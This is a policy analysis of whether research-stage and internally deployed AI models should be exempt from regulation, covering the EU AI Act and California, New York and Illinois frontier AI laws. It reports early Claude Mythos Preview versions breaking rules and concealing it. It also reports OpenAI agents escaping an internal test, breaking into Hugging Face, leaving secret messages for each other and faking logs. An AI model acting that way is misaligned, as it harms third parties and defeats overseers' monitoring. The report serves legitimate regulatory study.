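# Should research-stage AI systems be exempt from regulation, and under what controls?

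## What counts as a research-stage AI system, and what an exemption is

A research-stage AI system is a model or system that its developer has not offered to anyone outside the organisation, including one it is still testing before release. A research exemption frees research, or things used only for research, from duties that would otherwise apply. Many laws do not regulate a product until somebody sells it or puts it to use, and recent AI laws largely do the same. However, AI companies now use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release, and may never release some of them. The rules for research therefore now largely determine how those models are regulated.

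### From training run to public release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns patterns from enormous quantities of text, images and audio. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and by rewarding good outputs, testing as they go, until the results meet their specification. They then build the model into a system by adding an interface, filters, web access and software that lets it plan and act. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5.

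The later stages are use by staff, limited release and public release, though not every model goes through all of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives the dates for one case. During training, the company saved "snapshots" of the model at various points and kept a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. Early signs of unusual ability worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own computer systems. Staff received an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it offered the model to a limited set of partners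 for defensive security work only.

Six weeks of staff use is not unusual. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public saw it. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that the best internal models in February and March 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Research and use can also overlap. The paper quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Staff were already using several snapshots of it, more and more widely, during the late part of training, so there was no clear date when research on the model ended and its use began.

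Product law usually imposes duties from the point of sale. A prototype endangers few people outside the workshop, and its maker may still change or discard it, while a sale gives inspectors a finished object, a date and a seller to hold responsible. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the gaps in current AI rules to assumptions inherited from product law: that development and deployment happen at separate times, that the risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties therefore begin at market entry. Under the EU AI Act, most duties are triggered when a system is placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU, or put into service, meaning first used for its intended purpose. Putting into service includes the provider's own use, so it is open to argument whether the Act covers models that are only used inside the company.

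### Research on a model and work done by a model

That situation is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same definition, but add that the system must be functioning, performing tasks and generating value, whereas a tool in development is not yet operational.

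Mythos Preview was both an object of research and a tool in use. In some episodes, early versions of the model broke a rule and then concealed it, and Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activations, the numerical signals inside the network, to understand what was happening. That work produced knowledge about the model. Other employees used the model to do their jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams, taken before the model was announced. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but even a much smaller gain would make the model a tool in use. By May 2026, Claude, the model family that includes Mythos Preview, was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase.

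Much of an AI company's work is research. In Kwon and Casper's terms, a model that writes training code for its successor is "R&D" by the company's description and "operational" by function. The company can honestly call this research, but an exemption that lawmakers intended for the study of models may then cover any work that models do for researchers, which could be most of the work at a frontier AI company.

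Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) disagree with Apollo's definition. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, they define an internally deployed model as one that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. They object that a test of exclusive access leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside the company but are also on sale. That is a good objection if the concern is sabotage or error inside AI companies. Apollo's narrower definition is more useful for deciding on exemptions, because whether a model already on the market escapes the ordinary duties no longer depends on a research exemption.

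### How internal models differ from public ones

The exemption matters more if internal models differ from the public models that follow a few weeks later. Kwon and Casper argue that they differ systematically, starting with safeguards. Developers train public models to refuse harmful requests and add content filters and usage restrictions. Internal users are employees, so developers accept more risk for better performance and often use helpful-only models, which comply with any request. Stix and colleagues made a similar point in 2025 but called it speculative because outsiders could see so little. The Mythos Preview card confirms that a version without safeguards existed and that Anthropic ran some of its risk tests on that version. Testing is a good reason to keep such a version, but a helpful-only model behind everyday staff tools would be worrying because an employee could get help that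 the public version would refuse.

Access differs too. An outside customer reaches a model through a metered and logged connection with limited permissions. An employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and the model itself may be able to read private code, start training runs or call on other AI systems. These permissions tend to grow as staff come to trust the model. Anthropic reports that because Mythos Preview seemed so reliable, employees often gave it wider permissions than earlier models had and checked on it less. The company says Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched what its makers intended, but probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who can put clients in more danger than a careless novice because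 clients follow the experienced guide on harder climbs.

Public and internal models differ most in what outsiders can see. Outsiders can learn about a public model without its developer's help, through user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors. They have none of these sources for an internal model, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them. That is slightly too strong for 2026. Anthropic published a full card for a model it was not selling, and Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. California and New York also require large developers to send regulators confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. But in each case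 the information still starts with the developer. The card appeared six weeks after staff began using the model, Rein worked with Anthropic's cooperation, and the summaries contain the developers' own account.

Internal models also change without notice. Customers want a stable version, so developers have to release models in distinct steps, and each release is a natural time for a check. Inside the company, staff can retrain a model on private data, connect it to other systems or split it into several variants, and each change may look minor. These changes can still affect the public, because internal models help build the ones sold later.

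### Kinds of exemption

Lawmakers can draw a research exemption around an activity, a purpose, or a place or person.

- **By activity:** a company may test a model before selling it without meeting the duties that come with sale.
- **By purpose:** a model that somebody builds and runs only to do science stays outside the law.
- **By place or person:** a university, or a laboratory with approved containment, may do work that others may not do without a permit.

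The EU AI Act has exemptions based on activity and on purpose. One of its recitals, which are explanatory passages printed before the binding articles, also mentions exempting people who develop or use models for scientific research. But Pistillo doubts that a recital can widen an exemption beyond what the article provides.

The choice matters because each kind of exemption has different limits, as Mythos Preview shows. An exemption for testing would clearly have covered it during the 24-hour review, but much less clearly a month later, when researchers were relying on it for their daily work. An exemption for pure science would not have covered it at all, because Anthropic built a general-purpose assistant. A university exemption would have excluded Anthropic but might have covered an academic group running an equally capable model. Exemptions based on location also depend on the dangerous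 thing staying where it is, which is easier to guarantee for the contents of a flask than for software with an internet connection.

Any of these can be full or conditional. Under a full exemption, the researcher owes the regulator nothing, not even notice that the work exists. A conditional exemption holds only while the researcher meets stated conditions, typically notice to an authority, review by someone outside the project, containment, and reports when something goes wrong. The regulator may be able to impose a hold, which bars an experiment from starting or continuing until the researchers solve a problem. The exemption may also have a sunset, a date or event on which it lapses unless renewed. Drug trials are the familiar model, with oversight beginning when people understand the risks least. A company may give volunteers a drug it could not lawfully sell, but, as Kwon and Casper note,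 it must send the US Food and Drug Administration detailed protocols and results before and during testing.

A regulatory sandbox is something else again. It is a scheme in which a regulator lets a particular firm try a product under supervision, with some rules relaxed for a limited time. A conditional exemption is open to anyone who meets its terms; a firm has to be let into a sandbox, and the regulator watches the trial from the start. (Engineers use the same word for a computer environment cut off from other systems, in which they test a model. "Isolated test environment" is the safer name for that.)

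### Three views and where they part

Some people would exempt research until release, because they think the danger to the public begins at release and earlier duties would slow useful work. Others would keep the exemption but attach conditions to it, much as medicine does. Others would give the strongest models no exemption, because they think a model can be dangerous inside a company even if nobody sells it.

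Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can tell research from use. Kwon and Casper write that an internal model may pass from experiment to something the company relies on without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. Too narrow an exemption burdens honest research, but companies have an incentive to relabel their operations as research if it is too broad. Kwon and Casper suggest judging a system by whether the company relies on its work, whether it can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Regulators would mostly have to take the company's word on these points. A fixed limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to verify, but it might bear little relation to the danger.

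The views also differ on whether conditions can protect people without creating serious problems of their own. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose much more about internal models, but concede that disclosure can reveal research strategy to competitors and speed up the race between companies. They think companies could avoid most of this by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive detail only to regulators and trusted outsiders. Nobody has yet run such a system at full scale for AI, which is why the record in medicine matters so much to the argument.

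Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview is an example of self-review. The model passed, but Anthropic later wrote that it had not been aware of the level of risk when it first deployed the early versions internally. It then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with those early versions. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in monitored use after the review. A critic will conclude that the review failed, while a defender can answer that monitoring then caught what the review had missed, and that Anthropic changed the model's training and published an account of what happened.

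Finally, people disagree about whether exemptions have caused harm. To blame an exemption for an accident with an unreleased model, someone has to show that the exemption removed a specific duty and that this duty would have prevented the accident.

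## What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU AI Act exempts research in two paragraphs of Article 2, which defines the law's scope. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models built and used only for science. Article 2(8) exempts a developer's work on any system or model before selling it or putting it to use. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in some forty places, including the rules on testing, but did not change these two paragraphs.

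### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) fully exempts an AI system or model, and its output, if its makers developed it and put it into service specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption requires no notice or review and has no end date.

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI system or model before the provider, the Act's term for the developer, places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law, such as data protection law, applies throughout. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, according to the copy of the Act kept by ETO, an archive of AI laws.

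Lawmakers created the exemptions to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research, according to Recital 25 (reproduced online in AI Act Explorer). The recital separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the result goes on sale or into use. Any other system used for research stays within the Act, so a commercial chatbot is not exempt when a university uses it to summarise papers.

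The 2026 amendments kept the same starting point even for a banned product. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies to developers once they place such a system on the market or put it into service. According to a recital, it should not stop them from developing the underlying technical capabilities.

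### Whether the Act covers internal deployment

The Act does not mention internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's legal memorandum, acknowledges that internal models are "not obviously" within the Act's scope. Pistillo nevertheless identifies four readings of Article 2 that would cover them.

The most convincing argument that the Act covers internal use rests on Article 3(11). It defines putting into service as supplying a system to a user for the first time, or for the provider's "own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The supply can be free of charge. The provider determines the intended purpose, which for a coding agent built for a company's own engineers is use by those engineers. The Act's definition of an AI system also doesn't depend on whether the user works for the developer. On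 this reading, a company puts the agent into service on the day it gives employees in Dublin, for example, access to it.

Pistillo also argues that a company could be placing a system on the market by making it available within its own business, because EU product guidance interprets "commercial activity" broadly. He acknowledges that this would leave little difference between the Act's two triggers. The reading also strains the ordinary meaning of the words. On his reading, anyone in the EU who uses a system under their own authority is a "deployer", which could include the European staff of an American company. He also reads the Act as covering companies outside the EU when people use a system's output inside it, for example when researchers in California run an agent and send the results to colleagues in Paris.

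All four readings require some link to the EU. A company could probably avoid being covered under any of them by keeping an internal model, and everything it produces, away from its European offices, though that would be awkward once the model writes much of the company's code.

Winning this argument would also achieve less than it seems to, because most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as certain medical devices and tools for hiring or policing. A coding agent for engineers is not normally one of these. The duties that matter most to a frontier company apply to general-purpose models. Article 2(1) covers providers of those models when they place them on the market, and does not mention putting a model into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are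 placed on the market.

This is the hardest objection Pistillo tests. His main reply is that, under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff nearly always use a model inside a system, with an interface, tools and permissions, so internal deployment would count. He adds that excluding it would be perverse, because the Act would then cover weaker AI inside companies but not the most capable models.

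However, the same recital contains an exception, which his memorandum mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model only for internal work that is not "essential" to a product or service for outsiders and does not affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model helping its researchers is clearly internal. A regulator could answer that a model which writes most of the code behind a commercial product is essential to providing it. The Commission's guidelines use the same test. According to *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential in this sense or that affect the rights of people in the EU. This supports Pistillo's case but does not explain what "essential" means.

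Another weak point is that he relies on Recital 97 despite doubting Recital 109, which concerns scientific use. He thinks Recital 97 only helps to interpret an article, but a company could use his own argument against him, since Article 2(1) doesn't mention models that a provider only puts into service.

Another possible objection is that internal AI research falls under Article 2(6). The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can run in a pilot plant or in full production. He draws two tests from this, scale and purpose. "Model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study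 the fault, would pass both tests, but a training method that fixes weaknesses in current products would not.

He admits that the analogy is loose. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale. EU data protection law defines research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. If the Commission adopted that definition, many more projects at AI companies could count as scientific. They would still have to pass the "sole purpose" test, which a general-purpose assistant would fail.

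The objection based on Article 2(8) is weaker. The article exempts only the work that comes before a system is put into service. If giving staff a finished agent counts as putting it into service, the exemption ends at that point. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers all of planning, pre-training and post-training or only some of these.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, agrees with Pistillo on the practical point that companies cannot assume the Act exempts a model they keep in-house. She starts from OpenAI's finding that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She thinks the question matters especially for AI systems that could build new versions of themselves, since companies would often use these internally.

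No court has ruled on whether the Act covers internal deployment, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts. The Act probably covers a frontier model once staff in the EU rely on it to build commercial products, but a company could make a respectable case that it does not.

### What providers owe before release

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of discovering that a model meets this threshold. The provider may argue that the model poses no such risk. It must also evaluate the model, including by trying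 to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from attack.

The general-purpose AI code of practice sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, and several leading developers have signed. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development, and proceed with development, sale or use only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable. The Commission can challenge that judgment afterwards.

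Before placing a model on the market, a signatory also writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Pistillo points to two required items in it that concern internal use: how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The company must assign responsibility for managing systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

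Under the code, the deadline for a company's first report of a serious incident depends on the type of harm and is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) | 5 days |
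| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights duties | 15 days |

The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. It has more time to report a death than a security breach, presumably because a stolen model can go on causing damage.

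These duties could miss a model that its developer never places on the market. Under Recital 97, the duties for models begin when a model is placed on the market, and the Model Report is due before then. A company would therefore have to answer the code's questions about internal use only when it was preparing to sell the model. On the strict reading, staff could use Mythos Preview for six weeks without triggering a report to the AI Office, but offering it to outside partners would have triggered one if any of them were in the EU. Incident reports have the same problem. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

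Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. These powers do not settle whether the Act covers a model with no planned release, and the Commission would have difficulty using them on a model it did not know existed.

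### Tests on real people and places

The Act's clearest conditional exemption covers high-risk systems being tested outside the laboratory. Under the definitions in AI Act Explorer's *Article 60*, temporarily testing a system in real-world conditions does not count as placing it on the market or putting it into service, as long as the developer meets all the conditions. A developer that breaks them risks losing the exemption and having to meet the duties it had postponed.

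The developer first writes a plan covering the aims, methods, places, people and duration of the test, and sends it to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks products. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the developer may treat the test as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The developer also registers the test in an EU database under a single identification number. Tests in policing and migration go into a non-public section of the database.

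Each participant must normally give informed consent. Article 61, in Springlex's online edition, requires the developer to explain how to withdraw without giving a reason and how to ask for the system's predictions or decisions to be reversed or disregarded. The participant gets a dated copy of the consent. Police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the people involved and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

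A test can last up to six months, plus another six if the developer notifies the authority and explains why the extension is needed. Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or ignore the system's recommendations. The developer must report any serious incident to the authority and either fix the problem at once or suspend or end the test. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the developer is liable for any damage under ordinary liability law.

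These conditions are strong on paper, but treating silence as approval weakens them. An authority with few AI specialists could let a dangerous test begin by missing a deadline. Extending a test beyond six months requires only notice and an explanation, so the authority would have to intervene to stop it then.

This route previously covered high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The July 2026 amendments extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, including medical devices. For products in Section B, such as aircraft and machinery, the new *Article 60a* (AI Act Explorer) lets member states set up their own testing schemes. These must include most of the same protections, but need not require that decisions be reversible. This omission removes a safeguard where mistakes could cause the most physical harm, though it is understandable because nobody can undo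 the movements of an aircraft or a heavy machine.

The amendments also postponed the deadline for regulatory sandboxes by a year, to 2 August 2027. By then, each member state must have at least one running, alone or with other states. The AI Office may also open an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller firms. It can cover most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Each participant agrees a plan with the regulator, and that plan now includes any plan for real-world tests.

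Under the new timetable, the Act may for a time regulate the testing of some systems more closely than their sale. The testing rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, but the main duties for high-risk systems begin only on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply in the meantime.

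### Four systems under the Act

The differences are easier to see in particular cases.

Article 2(6) very probably exempts a model built only for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. Pistillo cites an OpenAI experiment with models similar in design to the outdated GPT-2, in which researchers forced most of the internal connections to zero to make the computation easier to follow. The article would not exempt a commercial model merely because interpretability researchers study it, since the company built that model for something else.

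If a company has an unreleased coding agent that helps build its successor, Article 2(8) exempts the work on the agent while engineers are training and testing it. Article 2(6) does not exempt the agent, because its purpose is to produce a better product. Once staff in the EU use it for real work, the company has probably put it into service. Whether the duties in Article 55 apply would then depend on whether the agent's work is essential to a product for outsiders. The company could argue that it isn't essential, because people would build the successor anyway, only more slowly. That argument is less convincing when the company's models write more than 80% of its code, as Anthropic's did in May 2026.

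In a silent test, a hospital tool makes predictions from current patients' data, but doctors do not see them. The test still takes place outside a laboratory, so Article 2(8) does not exempt it. If the tool is a high-risk medical device, Article 60 now allows the test with a plan, approval and patient consent. The predictions are easy to reverse because nobody acts on them. The test seems to count as real-world testing because it aims to find out how the tool performs on real patients, though the developer might object that a hidden prediction does not serve the tool's intended purpose. Medical-device law may impose its own conditions either way.

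The Act applies in full to a released chatbot, except for duties that have not yet taken effect. The provider must meet the transparency rules and the duties for general-purpose models, plus those in Article 55 if the model carries systemic risk. Further research does not restore the exemption for the released version, but work on an unreleased replacement may qualify under Article 2(8).

### Does the exemption invite arbitrage?

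Liane Colonna, a legal scholar, and an analysis in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* have criticised the research exemption for encouraging regulatory arbitrage, in which a company describes its work as research to avoid duties that would otherwise apply. The developer of the hospital tool, for example, could call the silent test a scientific study, publish a paper on it and later sell a product based on the same model.

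The usual reply is that the "sole purpose" test is narrow. A developer that already plans to sell the tool has a second purpose and cannot use Article 2(6), even if it calls the work research. If the plan to sell comes later, Recital 25 still brings the product under the Act when it goes on the market. It would also be hard for a general-purpose model to qualify, because its developer built it to do many things.

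This answers the criticism of the exemption's wording better than the criticism of how it works in practice. Most of the evidence of purpose is in the company's own plans and emails, and the company does not have to register its claim to the exemption or show anyone that evidence in advance. A regulator may therefore learn of a false claim only after a product appears or something goes wrong, and an internal model may never become a product.

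The text also leaves two gaps that a company could exploit. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo asks whether a general-purpose model could be exempt if it is part of a system built only for research. The exemption also covers output. A research-only model might discover a better training method, which the company could use in its next commercial model. The Act would apply to the commercial model on release, but might never apply to the research model.

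## What the United States and China require of unreleased models

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so its rules for unreleased models come from the states. California acted first, with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law has no general exemption for research and applies to a frontier model even if the developer never offers it to anyone else. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. SB 53 covered the models, but the state concluded that it did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

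### What SB 53 requires before release

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, but most other duties apply only to large ones.

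The revenue test can work as an unintended research exemption. An independent company could raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and use it only in its own laboratory. Because it would have no revenue from sales, it would be exempt from the duties on internal use. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but revenue is a poor measure of how far behind a company is.

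California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risks and review them before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". The framework also covers how they protect the weights of unreleased models and manage the risk that a model in internal use gets around human oversight. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the law sets no particular standards for these practices. Developers only have to explain whether and how they do them. But a company that violates its own framework breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

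The public report on a particular model is due only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment. A company could therefore let its staff use a model for six weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, before it had to publish anything about that model.

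In the meantime, California relies on confidential summaries. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of their frontier models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give the office in writing. The statute does not list what the summary must contain, so a company apparently need not name the models, describe their work or disclose how many employees use them. A company that had assessed little would have little to summarise, though its framework must at least describe how it assesses risks from internal use.

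The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from California's public records law. The full reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets the office and the attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it does not mention passing on the internal-use summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish their internal risk assessments, but legislators dropped this requirement to meet opponents' concerns. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be frank, but it leaves one emergency-management office to judge whether the summaries are frank.

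### Which incidents a developer must report

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report form asks whether the incident involved internal use, so the legislature clearly expected some incidents to come from unreleased models. Four kinds of event qualify:

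1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

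A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control.

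Because of these thresholds, the law mostly does not cover near misses, in which a safeguard fails but no serious harm follows. If thieves copied the weights of even the most capable unreleased model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft itself, whereas the EU's code of practice would require a report within five days. The developer would have to report a model's escape onto the internet only if the escape injured someone or did catastrophic damage.

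Legislators chose this deliberately. According to the committee's analysis, one of the changes they made to address opposition was to limit certain kinds of incident to "those that actually result in harm". SB 53's whistleblower protections use a broader definition, which includes unauthorised access to weights that causes only property damage, according to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*. But this definition helps determine which employees the law protects, not what their employer must report.

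Deception is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm and the only one with an exclusion for evaluations. The exclusion applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated it by reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, which measured how well its models could hack. If a model escaped during any evaluation and killed someone, the developer would have to report it.

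The exclusion is sensible because researchers often build tests to provoke a model into deceiving them, and the office would learn little from a report each time they succeeded. The thresholds for harm do far more than the exclusion to keep research accidents from being reported to the state.

### The finding on the Hugging Face intrusion

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. That is hard to dispute under most of the definition, since nobody reported an injury or the theft of a frontier model's weights. The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes autonomous cyberattacks, but there is no sign that this one caused anything close to $1 billion in damage.

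Deception is a harder case. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring, and the exclusion for evaluations arguably does not apply. The remaining issue is whether the conduct demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could answer that the agents only wanted the answers to a test. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents had joined an attack on another company and covered their tracks, which is how a much worse incident might begin. Snow's finding does not settle the point, because he spoke before the report came out. Nor does the office's later statement to Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

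At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Outsiders cannot easily check, because the summaries are confidential and the office does not have to start publishing anonymised figures on incidents until 2027. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. In September he told Mission Local that SB 1047, his broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

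### OpenAI's request for an amendment

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked the state to extend the law to frontier models during training and evaluation. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the change would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. By this OpenAI meant behaviour that might get past another organisation's defences and expose its confidential data. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

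This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but not much else. It would not cover a model that sabotaged its developer's own research or disabled monitoring inside the company, because neither act compromises a third party. The request also focused on monitoring, so unless the legislature changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a company might have to detect a future intrusion but not report it.

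Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, objected that the change could protect OpenAI from competition. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes him as saying that it would push costs onto "smaller upstarts", though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. The legislature could address much of his objection by applying the monitoring duty only to large developers, as it already does with the summaries.

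There is no sign that an amendment followed the request, which came ten days before the legislative session ended. In September, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks, as the Manteca Bulletin reported in *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules in response to the incidents, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting tougher law* (2026). Neither step amended SB 53's definition of an incident. In November, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), still listed getting enough information about serious incidents to the government among the things California needed to do.

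SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

### New York and Illinois

The governor of New York negotiated amendments that brought the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act close to California's law. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. The main difference for unreleased models is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. The bill that the New York legislature first passed in 2025 also exempted accredited universities doing academic research, an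 example of an exemption based on who does the work.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that all three states use the same computing threshold. Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases. The deadline runs from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company cannot wait until it finishes investigating. This matters for research accidents because the developer may take time to work out what its own model did. OpenAI, for example, connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its own testing days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it.

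A shorter reporting deadline helps only if the event counts as an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring those of California and New York. A summary by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, refers to "certain" unauthorised access to model weights, which suggests that Illinois does not count every theft either. New York and Illinois would therefore hear about a qualifying incident sooner than California, but may not hear about many more incidents.

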